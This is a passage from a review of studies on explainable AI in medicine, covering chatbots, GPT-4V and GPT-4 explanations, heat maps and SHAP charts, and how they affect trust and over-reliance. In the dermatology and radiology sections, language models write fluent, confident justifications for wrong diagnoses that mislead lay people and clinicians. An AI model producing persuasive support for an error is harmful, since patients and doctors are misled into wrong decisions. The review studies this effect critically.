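*Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combines charts with a chatbot. If a question resembles one that the software can answer by computation, a version of TalkToModel's T5 model translates it into a command. Other questions go to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model, which receives the patient's data, the chart on display and the recent conversation, and replies in prose. The chat panel can therefore contain both computed answers and explanations that Claude Haiku wrote itself.

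Thirty health professionals, 23 of them nurses, used the system for an average of 41 minutes. Their average rating for understanding rose from 3.77 out of 5 after the first task to 4.05 after the final one, which focused on the chatbot, and their trust rating rose from 3.37 to 3.88. The study had no comparison group and gave the tasks in a fixed order, so the increases could be due to practice as much as to the chatbot. Samimi and colleagues also excluded people who had engaged too little with the chatbot, which probably removed some of those who found it least useful.

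Scientific references seemed to matter most for trust, and 28 of the 30 participants described a positive effect. The researchers had checked the references by hand, so they were real. But a paper showing that high glucose predicts diabetes supports the general link, not the prediction for one patient. One participant took the references as a sign that the decision was "not generated by the AI system in error". The classifier was wrong for about 27% of test cases, and the references would have looked just as sound beside the wrong predictions.

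The system also displayed an "AI-observed range" for each important feature, which covers the middle half of the values among people who received the same prediction. It appeared next to the range in the medical literature, and 17 participants said that the overlap increased their trust. Samimi and colleagues had tried a wider band and chose the middle half partly because it matched the medical ranges well, so some of the agreement that reassured participants was built into the display.

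An early prototype included a view of the classifier's typical mistakes. Two nurses who helped with the design understood it but doubted its clinical relevance, and the final system's main views didn't include it. Leaving it out was understandable given their feedback, but it was the view most likely to help users recognise a wrong prediction. None of the study's tasks tested whether users could do this.

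### Conversation and over-reliance

The best evidence on whether conversation helps people reject wrong advice comes from outside health care. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person judged ten applications and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

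One group saw only the advice. A second group could explore explanations on a dashboard, and two others got them from chatbots with buttons and prewritten messages. One of these chatbots also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which called the same explanation methods and wrote its own replies.

| Group | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
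|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Button chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Button chatbot with prompts to compare reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The effect was strongest with the GPT-4 chatbot, whose users kept their correct answers significantly less often than dashboard users. People with explanations also adopted more of the AI's correct answers, but only users of the basic button chatbot adopted significantly more than people given advice alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. On average, every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

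Prewritten replies didn't prevent over-reliance. The button chatbots couldn't invent or distort a result, yet users who had the right answer and then got wrong advice kept their answer only about a quarter of the time. A template design like the Explainability Assistant's can make the chatbot's answers more accurate without helping people notice when the classifier is wrong.

The GPT-4 group also understood least well which features mattered to the AI's predictions, as measured by how well the three features each person named matched the SHAP ranking. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, because these participants spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Their trust ratings were no higher than those of the other groups with explanations, and if anything slightly lower, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown that this group over-relied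 on the AI the most.

Each participant saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, and He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. The participants were also judging strangers' loan applications, whereas patients asking about their own health may be more careful or more eager to accept a reassuring answer. Clinicians have knowledge that these participants lacked. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to health care, but a health chatbot would still need to be tested with wrong predictions before anyone could assume it avoids the problem.

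### A consumer example

Google has built a research prototype of a chatbot that answers people's questions about whether a model predicts they have insulin resistance, a condition that often precedes type 2 diabetes. *Insulin resistance prediction from wearables and routine blood biomarkers* (Metwally and Heydari, 2025) describes the model, which Google trained on data from 1,165 people who shared their smartwatch or fitness tracker data and had blood tests. The best version correctly identified 76% of people with insulin resistance and 84% of people without it. The chatbot, built on Google's Gemini, uses the person's data and predicted status to answer questions, and can search for information and run calculations.

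Five endocrinologists strongly preferred the prototype's answers to a base model's, finding them more comprehensive, trustworthy and personalised. This is evidence that specialists approve of the content, but it doesn't show whether users would understand the answers or question a wrong prediction. The prediction model would miss 24 of every 100 people with insulin resistance, and a clear, personalised explanation of why their results looked fine could discourage them from getting a blood test.

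In August 2026 Google's *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* announced a consumer feature that gives users a monthly summary of insulin resistance trends, with an AI coach to help them understand new information. According to pharmaphorum's *Google adds insulin resistance tracker to wearables*, the feature uses wrist-sensor data such as heart rate, sleep and skin temperature, and doesn't diagnose insulin resistance. The endocrinologists assessed the earlier prototype, so their verdict may not apply to the coach.

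The consumer feature may not match the accuracy of the full research model either. That model's AUC was 0.80 with blood tests but 0.70 with only wearable and demographic data. The consumer feature may use a different and better model, but when its coach explains a trend from wrist sensors, the underlying estimate could be considerably weaker than the one behind the explanations the specialists saw.

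## The 2026 skin-diagnosis experiments with lay people and doctors

In the loan-application experiment, explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether the same happens when people diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and whether doctors resist wrong advice better than the public. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. (A different Xu led the work on decorative reasoning described earlier.)

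### Two tasks and four kinds of assistance

The first experiment involved 623 people without medical training. After a short lesson on the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2, which was close to its usual accuracy.

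The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Their task was much harder. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most images showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a usually harmless rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

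The AI that the doctors used was right about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers selected the images. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8% on the four main diseases. The AI was therefore more accurate in the experiment than the same classifier would have been in a clinic.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of assistance:

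- the bare prediction, with the classifier's confidence
- a heat map of the image regions that influenced the classifier
- three similar images with the same label as the prediction
- an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images

The experiments also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half the conditions, people answered first and then saw the advice. In the others, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. This made eight conditions, with an average of 78 lay people or 19 doctors in each.

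### What GPT-4V received

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V received the photograph, the classifier's label and an instruction to explain the reason for the diagnosis. It had no access to a heat map or any other information about how the classifier had reached the label. It received wrong labels in the same form as correct ones.

For the lay readers' explanations, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V for a few short bullet points based on the image and the standard melanoma checklist, which covers features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. They told it to skip criteria without visual evidence, list only those it was certain of, and not refuse or worry about ethical concerns. They didn't ask it to point out if the image didn't fit the label. They acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident. A tool that let the model disagree with the label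 might have misled people less.

The heat maps and similar images came from the classifier's internal workings. The third explanation, the text, did not, and it had the largest effect on lay people.

### Lay people followed right and wrong advice

Lay people classified 69.7% of the images correctly before seeing the AI's advice and 75.8% after seeing it. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

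The average gain also doesn't show the large difference between right and wrong advice. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports published figures for the text and the bare prediction that match those in the preprint.

| Assistance | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
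| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall changes roughly match the average of the other two columns, weighted for 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones. For the text, that average is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points. For the bare prediction, it is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12, or about 4.7, which differs from the observed 4.8 only by rounding. Wrong answers did more harm with the text, but its overall gain was still larger because right answers helped more and were five times as common.

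All four overall gains were statistically significant, but the text's advantage over the bare prediction was not (p = 0.10). The text's extra benefit when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) were not significant separately, but their combined effect was. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with the text than with the bare prediction (p = 0.032), with a plausible range of 1 to about 22 points. A second test of the same contrast gave 4.8 points (p = 0.035). This is reasonable evidence that the text increased deference, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, and the p-values from both tests are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 in a study that ran many tests.

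### How accurate the AI has to be

An AI that was wrong more often would make the explanation less useful. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, and the effects in the table stay constant, the text does as well as the bare prediction when

$$13.4p - 21.1(1-p) = 8.6p - 14.6(1-p)$$

Compared with the bare prediction, the text adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong. These effects cancel out when the share of cases the AI gets right is $p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)$, or about 58%. If the AI were right half the time, people would lose 3.9 points with the text and 3.0 with the bare prediction.

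When the AI is only 58% accurate, however, both kinds of assistance make people less accurate than they were alone. The bare prediction helps only when the AI's accuracy is above about 63%, and the text only above about 61%. On these figures, adding the text raises average accuracy whenever the AI is accurate enough to help. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the text, even though it makes each of the AI's errors more harmful.

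The calculation assumes that the effects stay constant, but people might follow an AI less if they noticed it making more mistakes. The text's effects are uncertain, which makes the 58% uncertain too, so it shouldn't be treated as a safety threshold. But a classifier that is accurate overall can still fall below 58% for some group of patients, such as people with an unusual form of a disease. For them, the explanation would probably do more harm than the bare answer.

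Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a needless appointment as equal errors. The preprint reports results by diagnosis and by whether the AI was right, but not by both together, so it doesn't show how much of the 21.1-point fall came from false reassurance about cancer, which would be the most dangerous part.

### Poor explanations and misplaced confidence

Three dermatologists scored the heat maps, texts and similar images from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate. Xu and colleagues called an explanation high quality if its average score was at least 3 on both scales.

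When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and 11 points more than heat maps. Both differences were significant. When the explanations were good, all three kinds did about equally well. Poor heat maps and poor sets of similar images were less persuasive, but poor text still persuaded people.

Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint only weakly supports this. Its estimates are in that direction for GPT-4V's text when the AI was right, but the effect of explanation quality did not differ significantly between text and similar images (p = 0.37).

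Explanations that dermatologists scored highly could still mislead. The dermatologists judged whether the text fitted the image, and a text can describe an image accurately while supporting the wrong label. When the AI was wrong, high-quality text reduced accuracy by 12 points more than high-quality heat maps did (p = 0.033).

In one of the study's examples, the classifier labelled an atypical but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by noting that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Atypical moles are often somewhat asymmetrical, so a lay reader who checked the photograph could find the asymmetry. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but it often cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly met.

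When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence was also a worse guide to their accuracy with the text than with the other kinds of assistance (p < 0.001). Average confidence rose by 1.9 percentage points with both the text and the bare prediction, so the difference was not simply due to greater confidence.

### What happened with the doctors

Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of the images, and the correct diagnosis was among their top three for 16.1%. These rates are low partly because the doctors had only a photograph and an open-ended question. The AI's advice raised the first rate by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

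| Assistance | Gain in correct first diagnoses | Gain in correct diagnoses among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| GPT-4V text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Every gain in the table was significant. The text ranked last on both measures, but for first diagnoses the 8.1-point difference between it and the prediction alone was not significant. The data are compatible with the text lowering doctors' score by as much as about 21 points or raising it by as much as about 4. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the average for first diagnoses in this sample, but the difference could be due to chance.

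The text may have helped doctors judge when their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was significantly higher with the text (0.49) than without AI (0.08; p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, the other kinds of assistance weakened this link, but the text did not (p = 0.010).

This is encouraging, but a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence. The 0.49 is also measured against no AI at all, so some of the improvement may have come from the prediction rather than the text. The result for wrong advice is particularly fragile because doctors got so few of those images right.

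Xu and colleagues had also trained both classifiers to perform similarly on light and dark skin. With advice, the accuracy gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among doctors, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

### Whether expertise protects

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of assistance they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors relied on their training to resist the errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls this expertise a firewall. But the accuracy figures would be much the same if the doctors had often followed the wrong advice.

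Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so their accuracy could fall a long way. If the doctors' starting accuracy of 11.5% also applied to the images that the AI got wrong, it could have fallen by at most 11.5 points on those images, about half the fall among lay people who read the text. If half the doctors answered before seeing the advice, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, they would have given only about 22 correct initial answers on those images in total, spread over four kinds of assistance.

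Accuracy also doesn't reflect most of the over-reliance in this task. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, and a doctor first writes "ringworm" but switches to eczema when the AI suggests it. The doctor has followed wrong advice, but accuracy doesn't change because both answers are wrong. The lay task has only two options, so anyone who switches to the wrong answer switches from the right one, which lowers accuracy. A fairer test would count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but the preprint doesn't report this.

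The doctors' gains give some reason to think they did. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one for about 16% of images without the AI and about 60% with it, so they were adding many diagnoses they hadn't thought of. A doctor who can't identify a rash from a photograph may recognise the right answer when they see it, but may also accept a plausible wrong one.

Comparing the doctors with the medical students avoids one of these problems, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants in each group who were "deferential", meaning their final answers were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Both results suggest that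 expertise makes people less deferential, though the difference between doctors and students could plausibly be as small as 0.4 points.

But the measure doesn't separate following the AI from being unable to make the diagnosis. A doctor who ignored the AI and stayed at 11.5% accuracy would still have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both images on which the AI was wrong, and the study would then class this doctor as deferential. More knowledgeable participants are less likely to get both wrong, so they would look less deferential even if they followed the AI just as often.

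The comparison also pools all four kinds of assistance, so it can't support the claim in the preprint's discussion that students were more easily misled by the text in particular. Deference also didn't fall steadily with experience. It was 16.4 points lower among people with 10–20 years of experience than among those with one to three years, but only 3.1 points lower, and not significantly so, among those with more than 20. Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience" therefore overstates the preprint's results.

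The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%, a significant difference. But by definition, deferential people ended with wrong answers on both images that the AI got wrong, and many had probably answered them wrong at the start too. Each of the 12 images is worth 8.3 points, more than the 6.7-point gap, so the definition alone could account for much of the gap.

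It is still plausible that doctors resist wrong advice better than lay people, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. But the experiment gives much weaker evidence for this than a 21-point fall for lay people and almost none for doctors would suggest.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving a first answer made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Those who saw the advice first did better in the first round, but those who first answered alone caught up once they saw it too. When lay people reconsidered their answers without the advice, their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

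More participants were deferential when the AI's prediction came first, but none of the differences was significant. The deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people, and 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment, among doctors who read GPT-4V's text. Among doctors who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. The adjusted difference for doctors who read the text could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points lower to 29 points higher, a wide range that is expected with about 19 doctors per condition.

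Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author as saying that text presented first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. The preprint's figures suggest this but don't establish it. They justify testing the order again with many more doctors, because a clinical tool that shows its prediction and explanation as soon as a doctor opens the record puts the AI first by default.

### How close the tasks were to real decisions

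Xu and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. Participants saw no age, medical history or other information about the patient, and the doctors couldn't examine anyone. Participants also chose between "melanoma" and "nevus", whereas people worried about a mole normally decide whether to see a doctor. Someone who wrongly believes a mole is harmless might still book an appointment to be safe. Twelve images per person are too few to describe an individual's habits reliably, especially when only two or three come with wrong advice.

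As in the loan-application experiment, the lay participants judged strangers' cases, not their own. The results may also be specific to these classifiers, this prompt and the March 2024 version of GPT-4V. A newer language model might detect more often that an image doesn't fit its label, but if prompted only for supporting reasons, it might instead produce a more convincing argument for a wrong label.

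## Other trials with clinicians

The skin-diagnosis study had only about 19 doctors per condition, too few to show whether explanatory text helps or harms them. Two other experiments tested text on people trained to read medical images, and their main results were opposite. In one, radiologists did best when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step. In the other, text made doctors and medical students more likely to accept wrong findings.

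### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis as free text, which gave 2,020 answers. The cases came from a quiz series in the New England Journal of Medicine.

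The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4, which made the diagnosis itself from the same text and images. Of these, 24 got a short answer, 30 got a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and 23 got a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

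| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI, with a plausible gain of 5.3 to 19.2 points. It also did 7.2 points better than the short-answer group (p = 0.040), but the true difference could be as small as 0.3 points.

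Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging GPT-4's output better when they can read its reasoning. The results for wrong advice support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of the time) as with a short answer whose explanation was also wrong (30.6%).

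Most of the step-by-step text's advantage over the short answer seems to come from GPT-4's higher accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed about 92% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when they saw the step-by-step text and 89% when they saw the short answer. Multiplying these rates by GPT-4's accuracy gives about 74 correct diagnoses per 100 for the step-by-step group (0.80 × 92) and 67 for the short-answer group (0.75 × 89). This difference accounts for the whole 7.2-point gap. Roughly 4.5 points come from the one extra case in 20 that GPT-4 got right with step-by-step reasoning, and the other 2.7 come from radiologists following correct advice more often.

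The quality of the reasoning seems to have made little difference to whether radiologists followed correct diagnoses. With the step-by-step text, they did so 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained an error. In one published example, a woman had a tumour in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4 correctly suggested a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but it listed the removal of the eye as "pathological confirmation", although the case description gave no tissue results. A radiologist could have noticed this error and still been right to accept the diagnosis.

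The paper's further analyses give a mixed picture of how much the format itself helped:

- In a statistical model that took account of whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the short-answer group (p = 0.016).
- Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant, and the percentages imply that only eight cases qualified.
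- After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper reports a 7.0-point advantage over the short answer that was no longer significant (p = 0.081). It prints the same two figures for a comparison with the control group, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake.
- After adjustment for decision time and the length of the texts and answers, the advantage over the short answer shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since a step-by-step explanation is longer by nature and takes longer to read.

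GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists on these cases, so deferring to it more often would by itself tend to raise their accuracy. The trial is good evidence that radiologists did better with the step-by-step output as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the explanation helped them evaluate the diagnosis.

### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 people, from medical students to trainee radiologists, mostly in the UK and Romania. They chose people who could read a chest X-ray but were not specialists, because such readers are the most likely to use an AI's help. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

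Every participant reviewed 20 images with each of four kinds of assistance: the AI's finding alone, a heat map, a text explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that each kind of assistance came from a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the predictions. They selected the images so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. A generator trained on real radiology reports wrote the text explanations using the classifier's image features and predicted label. Three radiologists scored how much clinically correct information each explanation contained.

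Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of assistance. But when the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with heat maps (by 6.2 points) or with both together (by 7.3 points). Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other kinds of assistance.

Clinically accurate text was most harmful when it supported a wrong finding. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its explanation correctly described image features consistent with it. Similarly, in the skin-diagnosis experiment, text that dermatologists scored highly could still mislead lay people.

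The extra agreement helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, people did 6.6 points better with text than with heat maps, because poor text was less likely to stop them agreeing with the AI.

Combining text and heat maps worked best when correct findings came with good explanations and wrong findings came with poor ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When quality and correctness didn't match, accuracy with the combination fell by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). A doctor can't know in advance which situation applies. The researchers chose images to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the balance of gains and losses could be quite different in a hospital.

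Kayser and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data. Some of their effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps when quality and correctness matched remained significant.

### How far the two trials conflict

Neither trial shows that text helped doctors reject the AI's mistakes, so their results on wrong advice differ less than their headline findings suggest. Step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference for the radiologists compared with a short answer, and text led the less specialised readers to make more mistakes than heat maps did.

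The radiology trial also couldn't have measured a moderate effect on over-reliance. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and 23 radiologists judged each one, giving 92 judgements. A rough calculation from these numbers and those for the short-answer group suggests that the reasoning could have had any effect from lowering agreement with wrong advice by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 14. The chest X-ray study, which had about 510 judgements of wrong advice for each kind of assistance, found effects of 6 to 10 points, which are within that range.

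The two studies also used different comparison groups. The "short answer" in the radiology trial averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale, so the trial mainly compared longer explanations with shorter ones. In the chest X-ray study, people without an explanation saw only the name of the finding. If a few sentences of fluent text are enough to make an answer persuasive, both radiology groups could have been affected, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

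In the radiology trial, changing the format also changed the advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. A hospital deciding how to prompt a language model would realistically face the same combined change. A hospital with a separate classifier can't expect the same gain, because explaining a finished prediction doesn't make it more accurate. The chest X-ray study used the same classifier throughout, with the same accuracy, so its results are a better guide to the effect of explanatory text by itself.

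The tasks differed in how easily wrong advice could do harm. As in the doctors' skin-diagnosis task, a radiologist whose own diagnosis was wrong was no less accurate after switching to another wrong one, whereas a chest X-ray reader who accepted a wrong finding always made an error. Expertise may also protect radiologists from wrong advice, but the two trials can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

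The results with the list of five diagnoses suggest that more options don't necessarily lead to more careful thought. In the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63–80% of the time, even though the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues propose that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other possibilities. That could explain why doctors miss unlisted diagnoses, but it doesn't explain why they would pass over a correct diagnosis on the list.

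### Earlier trials with pictures and bar charts

Before language models became common in this research, explanations were usually heat maps or SHAP charts. Regulators had recommended explanations partly because they expected them to help clinicians notice when a model was using the wrong information. A large trial published in JAMA in 2023 tested whether they did, using deliberately biased models.

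The trial involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at test results and chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from normal and biased models, with or without image-based explanations.

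| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With explanations, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they lost to the biased models, and this difference could have been due to chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so even the largest plausible recovery would leave part of the harm in place. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes the trial's first author, Sarah Jabbour, who said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Readers need to know how to interpret a heat map before they can tell from it that a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray.

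Text might make the same fault easier to notice. A sentence saying that a model based its pneumonia prediction on the patient's age is harder to overlook than a coloured patch. But the software would need information showing that the model had used age, and a language model without access to the classifier's workings would probably write about the lungs instead. The JAMA trial showed the limits of one kind of explanation, but it didn't test whether text would work better.

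Explanations may also add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The last increase was not significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

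Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, showed SHAP bar charts to 23 health professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. A tool recommended whether to admit each patient to hospital. Participants first saw five invented patients with only the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with a SHAP chart and a plot of how the tool had scored earlier patients.

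One patient in each set had an emergency that the tool could not detect, because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19. In the first set, a man had kidney trouble after chemotherapy, and following the tool would have meant sending him home. SHAP bars could correctly show how the tool used the information it had without drawing attention to the danger, which was outside its scope. A plain warning that the tool doesn't consider complications of cancer treatment would have been more useful than a breakdown of the score.

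Before using the tool, 21 of the 23 participants considered explanations of individual recommendations important, but the explanations did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding. Wysocki and colleagues found some signs that participants agreed with the tool less automatically, but also that they used the explanations to confirm what they already thought. The study can't show which tendency was stronger, because each set had one misleading case and everyone saw the cases in the same order. Of the 23 participants, 22 also wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was, which the tool did not display.

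### Acceptance of advice about blood transfusions

Clinicians can accept advice more readily without making better decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied how readily 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations accepted a tool's advice. They made decisions about invented patients before and after seeing the advice, which was presented as a result alone, with a SHAP plot, or with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation.

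Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than in either of the other forms. Those who reported more trust, satisfaction and ease of use also tended to accept more advice. The abstract doesn't identify who wrote the clinical explanations, so the result supports explaining predictions in clinical terms, but not specifically using a language model to do it.

The outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these depends on whether the advice was right, so the extra acceptance could be appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

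The result suggests that a SHAP plot alone is a poor way to communicate with clinicians, which is useful for developers to know if doctors ignore their tool's good advice.

### What approval ratings can show

Much of the research with clinicians only collects opinions, often from very few people. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations for clinical tools and found that they typically had fewer than 25 participants. In one recent example, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5. The paper warns against taking these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

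Opinion studies of explanations written by language models have the same limits. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* had 12 cardiologists rate reports about normal and abnormal heartbeats. A language model wrote the reports from SHAP values, with instructions to use only the evidence supplied and to end with a caution about limitations. Eleven cardiologists reported more trust in the system. With so few people, the true share among similar cardiologists could be from about 62% to nearly 100%. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

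Interviews can reveal why clinicians like an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 cardiovascular professionals saw three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, ahead of counterfactuals and a short if-then rule. Ten said the SHAP explanation agreed with their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said they would have guessed the top factor, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

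Agreement of this kind makes an explanation plausible, and the researchers had partly arranged for it by having two experienced cardiologists check the patient's case and the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. This sensibly avoided distracting participants with odd examples, but it also meant the researchers couldn't see how participants would react to an explanation that conflicted with medical knowledge, which is the kind most likely to expose a faulty model.

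Nine participants also thought the SHAP chart showed something about how reliable the prediction was, although a wrong prediction can easily be based on familiar, sensible factors.

The interviews revealed more about practical problems. Participants wanted the chart to include normal ranges and changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little by itself, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. Some participants misread the counterfactuals, which were separate scenarios, as a sequence of steps. Six thought the scenarios could help in choosing treatment, although nobody had validated them as medical advice. A developer could fix such problems before testing the tool on real decisions, but might miss them in a trial that measured only accuracy.

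In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) measured more than ratings. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented hospital patients whom a model had identified as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Participants chose the five features they thought best indicated the risk, then could revise their choices after seeing feature contributions, a counterfactual or a rule.

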